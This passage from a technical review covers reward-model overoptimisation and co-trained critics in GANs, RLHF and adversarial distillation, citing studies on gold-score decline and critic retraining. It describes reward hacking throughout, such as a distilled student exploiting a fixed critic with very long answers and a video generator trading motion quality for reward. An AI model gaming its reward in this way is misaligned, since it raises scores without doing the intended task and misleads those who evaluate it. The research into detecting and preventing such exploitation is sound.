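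The reward depends on the choice of divergence to minimise. For $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ it is the log ratio minus a constant, as in imitation learning. For $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ it is the ratio itself, so a rare image with a ratio of 100 would get a reward of 100, while its log ratio is only about 4.6. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ therefore puts much more weight on images the generator misses, but it also magnifies the critic's errors on those images.

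On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, one training run needed about 18 times less computation than trying eight values for each of three settings. On CIFAR-10 the reduction was less than fourfold, and a coarser search needed less computation than training the policy.

### Fixed reward models for language models

Developers often train language models against a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Usually, people compare answers from the original language model, the reward model learns from these comparisons, and it then stays fixed while the language model trains to score higher.

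*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao and colleagues, measured the effects of optimising against a reward model's score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that Gao's team used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, and the team could then check whether optimising a smaller model's score also raised the gold model's score. The gold score rose for a while and then usually fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

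*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for the gold score as

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained and original language models. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The gold score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and is back at its starting level when the divergence is about 7.4 times as large. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 3, for example, the peak comes at 55 nats and the whole gain is gone by 403. A smaller $\beta$ moves the peak further away. Larger reward models and more data reduce the problem, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of data.

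Fixed reward models still cause this problem. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained language models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward score kept rising, but results on external benchmarks eventually fell. Training could continue longer when another language model periodically examined the answers and wrote penalties for bad habits the reward model seemed to favour. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) instead hardened reward models against deliberate attacks before using them. Language models trained with the hardened versions drifted less from their starting point, and an independent AI judge preferred their answers.

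### What retraining does and does not fix

Gao and colleagues' main experiments are an imperfect guide to GANs because their reward models learned only from the original language model's answers, whereas a GAN critic keeps training on the generator's latest samples. We would therefore expect a smaller $\beta$ in a GAN, with true quality declining later or not at all.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested an intermediate case with four rounds of collecting new comparisons of the current language model's answers, retraining the reward model and optimising again. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but some remained after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. These experiments used a gold reward model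 to score every new answer, whereas a GAN has only the rule that generated samples count as fake.

A critic and the system it scores could drift together towards outputs that people would reject. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that retraining both can make their shared errors persist unless something external anchors the process. In a GAN, the real samples serve as an anchor. The generator can't keep scoring well with strange images indefinitely, because the critic can lower its loss by learning to tell them from real ones. But the real samples anchor only realism, and they don't ensure that the critic learns quickly enough.

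Su, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *CoRe* how optimising a video generator against a score can fail. When they optimised the generator against a fixed reward model for 1,000 steps, the average reward across six measures of video quality rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of motion fell from 68.06 to 27.78. Retraining the reward model on current samples did not prevent a collapse. They then changed the objective so that the generator gained nothing from scoring above a matched real video, and added a term that kept its features close to those of real videos.

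| Training | Step | Motion | Image quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 81.38 |
| Retrained reward, old objective | 350 | 83.72 | 62.71 | 82.01 |
| Retrained reward, old objective | 450 | 16.67 | 57.61 | 71.88 |
| Retrained reward, new objective | 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 | 84.05 |

Capping the reward makes sense for any critic, because nothing in its training implies that a score far above those of real samples is an improvement. However, image quality under the new objective remained below that of the original generator.

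Su and colleagues also argue that a critic trained only on real and generated examples learns to judge whether an example is real rather than how good it is. They therefore trained their critic to give low scores to real videos with poor motion, much as Liu and colleagues chose high-quality images as their positive examples.

In *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026), a generator exploited a critic even though the critic kept training. In three runs, error fell for 15 to 20 steps, to 16% to 22% below that of the pretrained model. By step 50, two runs had lost roughly all of this gain and the third was 25% worse than at the start. On held-out data, the critic's AUC fell from 0.62 to chance level around steps 20 to 25, then rose to 0.64 as the generator deteriorated. A rise in held-out AUC after it reaches chance could therefore be a useful signal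 to stop. The researchers used a separate evaluation instead of the reward to choose which version to keep.

### Co-trained critics for language models

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct comparison of fixed and co-trained critics for language models. Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The researchers used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and had access to its written answers but not its probabilities. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a critic with the paired logistic loss to score the teacher's answers above the student's. The student learns by reinforcement learning, with the critic's score as its reward.

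The fixed critic was trained on answers from a frozen student and then used as an unchanging reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments), far longer than the teacher's. Training with the co-trained critic showed no sign of this over thousands of steps.

This is good evidence that co-training prevented one obvious kind of exploitation, but it is less conclusive about subtler kinds because the comparison is about answer length. The researchers also required an acceptable answer length when selecting models for their main results, so those results wouldn't reveal every problem that arose during training.

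GAD did improve the students. On a scale where 50 means equal to GPT-4o's reference answers, a student with 14 billion weights scored 50.0 before distillation, 50.6 after ordinary training on the teacher's answers and 52.1 after GAD, compared with 51.7 for the teacher. When the critic had no initial training, a smaller student scored 49.0 after GAD instead of 50.8, slightly below the 49.2 it scored after ordinary training.

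#### Keeping old answers in the critic's training

A critic that trains only on the student's latest answers can lose the ability to detect faults that the student may later repeat. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) therefore drew half of each critic batch from a pool of recent comparisons. As with the paired logistic loss for images, the optimal reward is a log ratio plus a constant. Here the ratio is an answer's probability under the teacher divided by its probability under the distribution of negative examples, so changing those examples changes the reward.

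In the paper's example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The optimal reward for A is then 2.77 higher than for B. If half of the negative examples come from recent versions of the student that gave each answer half the time, the difference falls to 2.01. The reward still favours A but reacts less to any one version of the student. It is a deliberately biased estimate of the current density ratio.

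The method scored between 1.0 and 2.0 percentage points higher than GAD on average, depending on the student and the AI judge. In one pair of runs, the critic's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once instead of six times. When accuracy is below chance, the reward favours the student's answers over the teacher's more often than not. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) also keeps old samples in its critic's training. Its critic distinguishes human answers from a model's, but the critic's score affects the reward only if a separate program has verified the model's answer, so the model can't earn a reward for wrong answers that resemble human writing.

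#### Distillation without a critic

Co-training may be unnecessary for distillation. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected the student's answers once, before training, and paired them with the teacher's. They then trained the student with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. The method matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, and training was ten times faster.

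The student's old answers were enough here, although the fixed critic in the GAD experiment failed. One likely reason is that the student learned from specific pairs of answers and never searched for new ones with higher scores. But the 2024 study of direct alignment found that such methods can also overoptimise, and its results fit the same formula as those for separate reward models.
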